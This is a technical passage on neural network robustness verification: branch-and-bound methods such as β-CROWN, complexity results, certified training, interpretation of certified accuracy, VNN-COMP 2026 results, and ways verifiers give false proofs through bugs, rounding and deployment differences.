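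The large network has ten times as many ReLUs as the small ones, but took about a third as long to verify as the small network trained on adversarial examples, because its training left fewer cases to check. Verification time also depends on how many rival classes bounds alone can rule out, and that number was higher for both networks trained with certified bounds.

For the first network in the table, Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier settled every test image. It found counterexamples for 4.38% and proved the other 95.62% robust, so certified accuracy equals robust accuracy. PGD had found counterexamples for only 4.11%, and the best earlier verifier could not rule them out for 5.82%.

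### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the query into cases, as mixed-integer solvers do internally, but can use any sound bound to deal with each case. A typical verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole input set. If it is positive, answer "proved".
2. Attack the network. If the attack finds a counterexample, return it.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and split the query into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0.
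4. Bound the margin in each new case. Discard the case if the bound is positive or if no input satisfies its conditions.
5. If a remaining case has no unstable neurons, solve it exactly. Either its minimum is positive and the case can go, or the minimising input is a counterexample.
6. Put the other cases on a list, take one from the list and return to step 3. When the list is empty, answer "proved".

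In the example, the first bound is −0.25 at best. The verifier splits the first neuron at x = 0, which gives the two cases at the start of this section. If it recalculates the second neuron's range in each case, that neuron becomes stable too and both cases are exact. The verifier can also keep the second neuron's old range of [−2, 2] and its lower line 2αx. For x ≥ 0, α = 0.5 gives 0.25 − x + x = 0.25, and for x ≤ 0, α = 0 gives 0.25. Both bounds are positive, so one split is enough.

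Early verifiers of this type ran a linear programming solver on every case. CROWN's backward substitution is much faster and runs well on graphics processors, but on its own it ignores the conditions that splitting introduces. Suppose the first neuron in the example is active (x ≥ 0) and the second is inactive (2x ≤ 0), so the case contains only x = 0. With these states, f is 0.25 − x, but CROWN minimises this over the whole interval from −1 to 1. It gets −0.75 at x = 1, which is outside this case. No neurons are left to split, so the search cannot settle the case.

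Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, fixed this by adding a term for each split. For a case with z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz to the expression it is minimising, where β is any number from 0 upwards. Since z is never positive in this case, the term can only lower the expression there, and the result is still a valid lower bound. (For z ≥ 0 it subtracts βz instead.) In the stuck case, z is 2x, so

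f(x) ≥ 0.25 − x + 2βx.

With β = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.25. The verifier improves the β values by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does with its slopes. When the conditions of a case contradict each other, the bound can grow without limit, which shows that the case is empty. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete, whereas branch and bound with plain CROWN needs a separate linear programming check for empty cases.

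For fixed ranges in the earlier layers, the best β-CROWN bound is the same as the linear program's, but β-CROWN lets the verifier handle more cases. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 queries about a CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit per query. BaBSR, a search that uses a linear programming solver, averaged 1,021 cases and 2,368 seconds per query. With the same rule for choosing neurons, β-CROWN averaged about 510,000 cases and 226 seconds.

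The choice of which neuron to split also affects the number of cases and the running time. BaBSR's rule quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. A later rule, filtered smart branching, takes the most promising candidates from that estimate and computes bounds for them before choosing one. It cut the average to 208,000 cases and 118 seconds.

MN-BaB uses joint constraints on groups of neurons, which takes more time per case but is meant to reduce the number of cases. The approaches can also be combined. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN relies mainly on branch and bound, but for smaller networks it uses a mixed-integer solver after α-CROWN has tightened the ranges.

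### Why the search ends and why it can take so long

Each split settles the state of one unstable neuron. If the network has N unstable neurons, none remain after at most N splits along any branch, and linear programming then gives the exact answer. So the search always ends, but it may have to go through up to 2ᴺ cases.

No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a "yes" quickly, given the right evidence. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

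Katz and colleagues argued for this result by encoding 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The encoding uses one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces "not C" by 1 − C. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three entries of a clause, the network computes

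1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up the clauses. An input that brings the sum to the number of clauses is a satisfying assignment, so a verifier that could always find such an input quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The difficulty is that a network's inputs don't have to be 0 or 1. If every input is 0.5, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause evaluates to 1, even when the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by also computing

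ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 gives 0, which this range allows. Requiring the result to be exactly ε closes the gap, because only x = 0 and x = 1 produce that value.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this part of the proof and another. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the evidence, without showing that its coordinates can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Fixing the pattern reduces the problem to a linear program, and any linear program with a solution has one short enough to write down. Verification therefore takes only polynomial time for networks in which the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

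Sälzer and Lange show that verification can be hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a property of such networks, the opposite task to finding a counterexample, is coNP-hard whatever full-dimensional polyhedron serves as the input set. Restricting the inputs to a small box therefore doesn't remove the worst case, although it usually makes more neurons stable. Having few inputs helps, but *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method in how its running time depends on the number of inputs.

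One might suspect that these constructions are fragile, and that a little noise in the weights would make the hard cases easy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, rules this out as a general rule. The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard. Soltanalian encodes each clause with four ReLUs so that the network's largest output is exactly

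(number of clauses − fewest clauses any assignment leaves unsatisfied) / 3.

This network needs nothing extra to exclude inputs like 0.5, since rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. For m clauses, the largest output is at least m/60 above or below the query's threshold. That distance grows as fast as the total effect of the noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, on every weight and constant, the correct answer to the query stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). A complete verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. Most researchers consider it very unlikely that such a method exists.

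These results all concern the worst case, and a network trained on photographs is not built to encode a 3-SAT formula. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, however, consists of 100 small networks that are built from satisfiability problems, with between 2 and 100 inputs.

Difficulty also depends on how a network is written, and not just on the function it computes. ReluSplitter is a tool that rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify, and Ladner and colleagues list 120 competition instances made with it. A single neuron is enough to show how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and simply outputs z. The expression

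2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows each of them to output anything from 0 to 0.5, so the expression may appear to be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. The verifier must now split neurons to recover a value that it previously had for nothing. Two networks can thus agree on every input, and so have the same robust accuracy, while a verifier with a time limit certifies very different shares of their inputs.

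### Smooth activation functions

Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight pieces, which linear bounds can match exactly. A smooth function such as tanh or GELU stays curved however often the verifier splits it, so the linear bounds get tighter as the pieces get shorter but generally never become exact.

Whether the search ends depends on the true minimum of the margin. Suppose the network has one input between −1 and 1, and on a piece of width w the verifier's bound is at most w² below the true minimum on that piece. If the minimum over the whole range is 0.01, pieces narrower than 0.1 are enough, so the verifier needs just over 20 of them. If it is 0.0001, the verifier needs just over 200. With ten such inputs, and pieces of the same widths in every direction, these numbers become about 10¹³ and 10²³.

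More generally, if the bounds approach the true values as the pieces shrink, the verifier eventually proves any property whose smallest margin is above zero. If the smallest margin is negative, continuity guarantees a small region of counterexamples around the minimum, and testing a point in every piece will eventually find one. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the verifier may never finish, because the lower bounds may approach zero without reaching it, and the only input that breaks the property may be a single point that the search never tests. This problem doesn't arise for ReLU networks, because linear programming computes the minimum of each final case exactly.

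A verifier for smooth networks is therefore complete, in this report's sense, only for queries whose smallest margin isn't zero. That exception would rarely matter in practice, but very small positive margins are a more realistic concern because they can make the number of pieces enormous.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) develops a practical version of this search called GenBaB. It splits the range [l, u] of a value inside the network into [l, p] and [p, u], then bounds each case using linear bound propagation with β terms. It can also split the inputs of operations that take two values, such as the multiplications in transformers.

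For each type of function, GenBaB looks for the split point p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, because the best point is not always zero or the middle of the range. It does this in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores the results in a table, so during verification it only has to look up the nearest entry. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, and the same table is reused for every query about that network.

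GenBaB must also choose which value to split. Computing a full set of bounds for every candidate would take too long, so it saves the linear bounds on each internal value from the first pass. To judge a candidate, it recomputes only the lines that the split would change, then uses the saved bounds to go directly back to the input. This estimate determines only the order of the splits, so a poor one can waste time without making a proof wrong.

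Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 images with ε = 1/255, keeping only images that plain CROWN couldn't verify and PGD couldn't break. On a small network with sine activations, optimised bounds without splitting verified 4 of 100 images. Splitting in the middle of the range, with a rule adapted from ReLU networks for choosing neurons, raised this to 9. Most of the gain came from the new rule for choosing neurons, which raised it to 56. Adding the table of splitting points raised it to 60. On a tanh network for handwritten digits, splitting didn't increase the number of verified images from 65. Shi and colleagues attribute this to initial bounds that were too loose on the remaining images.

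In another test, GenBaB settled all 23 queries. The networks compute operating plans for electric power plants, and the queries test whether these plans satisfy physical constraints that involve sines, squares and products. An attack found a counterexample for one query, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, it proved only 16.

### Complete verifiers with a time limit

A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves queries undecided, and the limits can be tight. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the queries in one competition benchmark share at most six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes each if there are 100.

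Tjeng and colleagues limited their verifier to 1,200 seconds per image. On the small network trained on adversarial examples, it found counterexamples for 4.21% of the test images and proved robustness for 92.79%. The other 3% remained undecided, although the verifier settled every image for the network in the first row of the table, which has the same architecture.

Branch and bound can improve its bound with more time by continuing to split, whereas repeating a single pass of bound propagation, such as CROWN, gives the same bound. If the search stops early, the smallest bound among the open cases, together with the cases already proved, still gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Wang and colleagues used β-CROWN in this way on 1,000 handwritten digits and a network with about 500 neurons. It certified 69.9% of the images, while PRIMA, a strong incomplete verifier that relaxes several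 neurons together, certified 51.0%, with average times of 102 and 159 seconds, respectively. Splitting allowed β-CROWN to prove much more than a single convex relaxation can, even though the search was unfinished on many images.

But a complete verifier can run out of time on inputs that an incomplete one certifies. Tjeng and colleagues tested one digit network trained with a method designed around semidefinite programming, a different type of relaxation. Their complete verifier certified more images overall than the incomplete verifier that goes with that method, though it ran out of time on 372 images that the incomplete verifier proved robust.

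## How to read a certified accuracy figure

A certified accuracy figure does not show how many of the remaining inputs have a counterexample and how many are undecided. The undecided ones could go either way, so if the verifier is sound,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ certified accuracy + undecided share.

The upper limit is also 100% minus the share of inputs with a counterexample. If a paper doesn't give the undecided share, accuracy under attack can serve as the upper limit instead, though it may be looser.

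### Ranges for six networks

Challenging Certified Training is a benchmark in the 2026 VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. Its six networks were trained with certified training, a family of methods (explained below) that make networks easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results from running the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, and those timeouts alone took about 830 hours.

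CNN-7 is the network design that most papers on certified training use, and Wide CNN-7 is a version with wider layers. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column gives the upper limit, which is certified accuracy plus the undecided share.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Undecided share | Range for robust accuracy |
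|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

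At ε = 2/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy is 5.76 percentage points higher than the wide network's, but this doesn't establish that CNN-7 is more robust. The wide network's range of possible robust accuracy contains the whole of CNN-7's, so CNN-7 could be more robust by as much as 12.34 points or less robust by as much as 8.57. The wide network also has fewer images with known counterexamples, 25.39% compared with 27.38% for CNN-7 (both figures include images that the network gets wrong without any perturbation).

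Which network is more robust depends on what share of the undecided images are robust. If that share is the same for both networks, the wide network is more robust whenever the share is above about 74%. The decided images are a poor basis for estimating it, because the verifier ran out of time on the images that were hardest to decide, which may well have unusually small margins.

The ranges for the other two pairs also overlap, but are much narrower. At 8/255, CNN-7 is at most 2.23 points more robust than the wide network and at most 0.43 points less robust. So either network could be the more robust one, but the difference is small.

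Such results show that one network is more robust than another on the tested images only if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's upper limit and both figures use the same ε. The CNN-7 networks in the first and third rows have certified accuracies of 66.04% and 35.49%, but the third-row network was certified against changes four times as large. Its figure implies only that its robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 is at least 35.49%, because an image that is robust within the larger distance is also robust within the smaller one.

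### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The organisers ran them on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, each of which at least half of the participants had voted for, and an extended track had six more. The 30 benchmarks contained 3,618 instances and ranged from image classifiers to aircraft controllers and power grids, including a vision transformer.

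A tool's points on each benchmark are rescaled so that the best tool gets 100, and its final score is the sum over all benchmarks. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400, followed by Vibecheck (2,278.6), PyRAT (1,813.6), NeuralSAT (1,725.5) and NNV (1,149.5). Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

A benchmark score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. On Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by settling 38 of the 60 instances. Penalties can also give a tool a low score even if it settled most instances. NeuralSAT settled 89.2% of the instances on a benchmark of sentence classifiers but scored zero because it lost points for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples.

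The share of instances that a tool proves in the competition is also not a certified accuracy, because the people who propose benchmarks often select instances by difficulty. For Challenging Certified Training, they sorted each network's queries by how long α,β-CROWN had taken, then drew two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. Queries that had timed out therefore make up 30% of the benchmark but only 4.99% of the original queries.

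The ranking also reflects tuning that an ordinary user may not do. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, points out that developers see the competition's benchmarks beforehand and can adapt their tools to them. König instead ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers from the literature, using 100 images for each.

The verifiers often succeeded on different queries. In König's study of 2,500 queries about ReLU networks for handwritten digits, at least one of the five CPU verifiers settled 1,913 queries, but all five settled only 42. At least one of the three GPU verifiers settled 2,308, and all three settled 948. Researchers can combine such results because, if every verifier is sound, a proof from any one of them is enough to show that an input is robust. Counterexamples from different tools can likewise lower the upper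 limit on robust accuracy.

### What complete search adds

SuperSimple, one of the 13 tools, helps show how much of the winner's result depends on splitting queries into cases. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote it as a deliberately minimal baseline, and it came ninth. It first runs a PGD attack. If that fails, it computes plain CROWN bounds and then α-CROWN bounds, which optimise the slopes. If the bounds still aren't tight enough, it returns "unknown" without splitting the query.

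| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | Counterexamples: α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| CORA | 180 | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| MalBeWare | 150 | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| Whole regular track | 3,373 | 544 | 1,982 | 1,007 | 1,182 |

Over the whole track, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that a simple attack can find many of the false properties, while most of the proofs needed more than SuperSimple's bounds. Complete search doesn't explain all of the difference, because SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a graphics processor and is recorded as taking part in only 17 of the regular benchmarks.

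The size of the gap varies greatly between benchmarks. On the aircraft collision avoidance networks of ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN proved 85 properties that SuperSimple didn't. On the malware classifiers of MalBeWare, it proved only one more. The CORA benchmark tests image classifiers with short time limits. Most of its instances turned out to be false, so a better proof method had fewer to prove. Even α,β-CROWN left 28 CORA instances undecided.

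The result of 0 against 127 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, is partly due to how the benchmark was made. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, so the first of SuperSimple's two proof steps had almost no chance of succeeding. If those images had been kept, both tools would presumably have verified many of them. The second step, α-CROWN, could still have succeeded. It may have failed because the optimised bounds were too loose, or because 100 seconds per image was too little time for networks of this size without a graphics processor.

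Results on a full test set give a fairer comparison. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists published figures for CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP. At ε = 2/255, certified accuracy was 51.35% with an incomplete verifier and 63.24% with a complete one, a gain of almost 12 percentage points. At ε = 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, a gain of less than one point.

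The choice of verifier can also change which network looks best. Kaulen and colleagues ranked networks by incomplete bounds and by complete verification, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the orders are identical. The correlation was 0.33 for ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 and 0.98 for twelve at 8/255.

A longer time limit may matter less than the choice of method. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the same networks still performed best. At 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for another method, SABR. But they warn that short limits may favour smaller networks in comparisons between architectures, which is relevant to the wide CNN-7 and its 1,433 timeouts.

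### Certified training

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores poorly against its rivals. Ordinary training computes the loss on the original image, and adversarial training computes it on an altered image that an attack has found. Certified training uses an incomplete verifier instead. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin against each rival class over the whole box around the image, and the loss is what the network would incur if all of these bounds were its actual margins. For a given image,

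loss under attack ≤ largest loss in the box ≤ loss from the verifier's bounds.

Training a network to reduce the verifier's upper bound on the worst case limits the true worst case, but it also favours weights for which the verifier's bounds are tight. Certified accuracy can therefore rise because the network becomes more robust, easier to verify, or both.

Training with tighter bounds often works no better than training with looser ones. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same digit classifier with several relaxations and measured certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. Interval bounds, the loosest, gave 86.8%, while CROWN's linear bounds gave 70.2% and zonotopes 69.8%.

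Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to how the loss responds to changes in the weights. CROWN's lower line switches between slopes of 0 and 1, so a tiny change in the weights can make the loss jump. The gradient, which training follows, doesn't reflect these jumps. With other relaxations, the loss is continuous but very sensitive to the weights. Interval bounds avoid both problems, and the leading methods still use them. Training with interval bounds alone is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

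Networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. MTL-IBP reduces this cost by mixing two losses,

w × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − w) × (loss under attack),

where a larger w puts more emphasis on being easy to certify. SABR computes interval bounds on a smaller box, placed around an altered image that an attack has found. Both methods have settings that trade one kind of accuracy for the other. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, Kaulen and colleagues obtained one SABR network with 42.10% ordinary accuracy and 27.42% certified accuracy, and one MTL-IBP network with 39.75% and 30.67%. Neither is better on both counts, so certified accuracy alone can't show which method is preferable.

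A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect the training method more than the network's fragility, as with the two CIFAR-10 networks compared in the first section. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues report a similar pair for handwritten digits at ε = 0.1. The adversarially trained network withstood attack on 98.95% of the images but had a certified accuracy of almost zero. The network from certified training withstood attack on 98.58% and had a certified accuracy of 98.52%. The second network is the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee, even if the first is slightly more robust, because almost all of the second network's robustness is proved.

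The same problem can arise when comparing two networks that both come from certified training. Kaulen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks with published settings for ε = 2/255 and verified them using only CROWN. The IBP network had a certified accuracy of 53.21% and withstood attack on 57.50% of the images. For the MTL-IBP network, the figures were 50.09% and 68.76%. IBP has the higher certified accuracy, but the ranges between certified and attack accuracy overlap, and complete verification would probably reverse the order. The original MTL-IBP network, trained with the same settings, had a certified accuracy of 63.24% under a complete verifier, above the IBP network's upper limit of 57.50%.

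Low figures can also come from poorly chosen settings. CROWN-IBP, a method that combines interval bounds with CROWN's linear bounds, reached 67.60% ordinary accuracy and 57.11% certified accuracy in *CTBENCH* at the same ε. After a broader automated search for settings, Kaulen and colleagues obtained 76.33% and 60.94% with the same method. They conclude that much of the apparent progress since the early methods came from comparing newer methods with poorly tuned older ones.

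### From the tested images to new ones

A certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 images means that the verifier produced proofs for 6,604 of those images and the boxes around them. The proofs do not cover images outside those boxes. Estimating how often the network will be robust on new images is a statistical problem, like predicting an election from a poll.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) takes this step with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. Suppose a test set contains m images, drawn independently from the same source as the future ones. With probability at least 1 − ψ, the share of all images from that source that the verifier would certify is no lower than the share in the test set minus

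t = √( ln(2/ψ) / (2m) ).

(The paper's own bound includes another factor, because its guarantee for each example is itself only probabilistic. The proofs discussed here don't need it.)

For 95% confidence, ψ is 0.05, and t is about 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 images, 4.3 with 1,000, and 13.6 with 100. Moving both ends of CNN-7's range outwards by t gives about 64.7% to 74.0% for robust accuracy on new images. Undecided images account for 6.58 points of the range's width and sampling error for about 2.7, so a larger test set would narrow the range less than settling more of the queries.

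Sampling error matters much more with small test sets. In the sentiment example from the first section, the verifier DeepT certified 60 of 66 sentences, or 90.9%. If those sentences were a random sample, the same calculation would guarantee a certification rate of only about 74% on new sentences from the same source.

The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers in this field commonly try many training settings and keep those that score best on the test set. They did the same so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using separate validation images. At ε = 2/255, the networks chosen this way gave consistently worse trade-offs on the test set. The validation images came from the training set, which may have left fewer images to train on and caused part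 of the drop. Choosing a network on the test images doesn't invalidate the proofs for those images, but the figure is likely to overstate certified accuracy on new ones.

Claims about a training method, rather than one finished network, carry a different kind of uncertainty, because training starts from random weights and each random seed produces a different network. Le and Cao trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds and ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 images for each (*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, 2026). At ε = 0.007, average certified accuracy was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks, while ordinary accuracy varied by only 0.057 points.

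Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness. None gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points, so Le and Cao argue that such results are unconvincing. That conclusion goes further than their experiment supports. They used ordinary training, which does nothing to make networks easy to verify, and allowed five minutes per query, so some of the variation may reflect how hard the networks were to verify rather than how robust they were. Networks from certified training seem to vary far less. When Kaulen and colleagues trained theirs with three seeds each, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points.

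Even small variation between training runs can matter when two networks have similar certified accuracy. If each run's certified accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 in the first table differ by 0.89 points, which could easily be due to the random seeds.

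## When a "proved" answer is wrong

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy only if every "proved" answer it counts is true. The verification methods described so far are sound in exact real arithmetic. But a verifier is a program that can contain bugs, and it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results. The deployed network may also run on different hardware and software, and so compute a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed. Any of these problems can make a "proved" answer false, even when the property is well chosen.

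### Errors in the code

A false proof is hard to notice because only a counterexample can expose it. Zhou and colleagues recount that in VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou returned "proved" for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of these answers. The organisers later described the results as unsound in their report.

To catch errors like this, Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench, the set of 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples described earlier. A verifier is wrong if it returns "proved" for a region containing any of these counterexamples. They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, giving each 100 seconds per query.

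α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. These networks have 20 of the planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN "proved" 10 of the 20 regions when it split neurons and 7 when it split the input set. For NeuralSAT, the figures were 10 and 4. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the pooling window always moves by exactly its own width. When this wasn't true, the library returned invalid bounds without any warning. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

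The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 10 regions in a tanh network and 19 of the 20 regions in the vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, but the exact cause is still unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither supports the transformers.

Finding no false proofs on SoundnessBench is fairly weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because a verifier that times out can't give a false proof. Agreement between two verifiers is also not always independent confirmation. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same wrong answers because they relied on the same faulty code in a shared library.

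### Rounding inside the verifier

Floating-point numbers have fixed precision, about seven decimal digits in the common 32-bit format. Because the computer rounds after each operation, a computed lower bound can end up slightly above the true minimum. If the true minimum is just below zero, the computed bound can then be positive, and the verifier reports a false proof.

The standard remedy for rounding errors is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With two decimal places, for example, 1/3 becomes the range from 0.33 to 0.34, which contains the true value. Rounding errors can then make the bounds looser but never invalid.

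Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran several verifiers on nine queries from SAT ReLU, the competition benchmark built from satisfiability problems. They turned off the attacks that usually search for counterexamples before the verifier attempts a proof. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN returned "proved" for two queries that have counterexamples, and on a GPU it returned "proved" for one of those two. PyRAT made both mistakes on a GPU. In the 2026 competition, with its attacks on and its own choice of settings, α,β-CROWN answered all 100 SAT ReLU queries correctly. Attacks can hide errors in the proof procedure because the verifier never tries to prove a property that an attack has already refuted.

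Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding. They didn't rule out other causes, but this benchmark is unusually sensitive to rounding. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample must make one of the network's outputs zero or negative, and that output is positive for any input containing a value other than 0 or 1. The smallest margin is therefore exactly zero whenever a counterexample exists, so even a tiny error in the wrong direction gives a false proof.

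Outward rounding can be slow. PyRAT offers it only on ordinary processors, because the software library it uses on graphics processors provides no control over rounding. With outward rounding, PyRAT settled only one of the nine queries within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the time the processor spends switching between rounding modes. Their own solver, JET, rounds outwards on graphics processors too. It gave no wrong answers but settled only two of the nine queries.

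Complete verifiers often pass cases to an optimisation solver, which makes its own rounding errors. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) shows that someone can deliberately build a network whose actual robustness differs radically from what a complete verifier computes. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity report that this network misled three verifiers that use optimisation solvers. It didn't mislead the bound propagation tools they tried, such as β-CROWN and DeepPoly.

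### The network that actually runs

Even a verifier with no bugs and careful rounding proves a property of the network as computed in exact real arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its calculations, and its results depend on the order in which it adds numbers, so its outputs can differ from those the proof covers.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 2. If it starts with 1000 and adds the small numbers one at a time, it rounds each sum back to 1000, so the total is 1000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 10 and then 1010, which is correct. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, it may also vary from one run to the next.

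Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network but unsound for the deployed one. Their proof uses only a sum of fixed numbers and a verifier that uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding. They assume that the deployed network uses standard floating-point arithmetic with any fixed rounding mode and may add the numbers in any order. The verifier's interval always contains the true sum, but for some lists of numbers and some orders in which the verifier adds them, the deployed network can produce a result outside the interval.

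In the three-digit example, a verifier that adds the small numbers first never rounds, so its interval contains only 1010. The statement "the sum is at least 1010" is true for real numbers but false for a computer that starts with 1000. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would still give the true sum. Szász and colleagues extend the result to linear bounds and zonotopes, which reduce to nearly the same interval calculation when the inputs are fixed.

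The verifier's lower bound holds for the deployed network if the verifier adds the numbers in the order that gives the smallest deployed result. Szász and colleagues show that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce this order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common or large in ordinary networks. Rounding differences are usually small and matter only when the margin is also small. If rounding can change each class score by at most δ, a proof that the margin is above 2δ also covers the deployed network. But verifiers usually check only whether the margin is above zero.

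An attacker can deliberately make the gap much larger. Szász and colleagues altered a digit classifier so that it behaved normally in some computing environments and failed in others. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. A supplier could in principle deliver a network that passes verification and then misbehaves in use.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN and DeepPoly, on four types of altered network. A verifier passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images. All eight passed on one type and four passed on another, but none passed on the remaining two. One of those two types misbehaved in none of the eight environments tested, so in that case the verifiers missed a possible failure rather than an observed one. The verifiers had no information about where the networks would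 run. Their developers aimed to verify the real-number network, but a user who needs a safe product cares about the deployed one.

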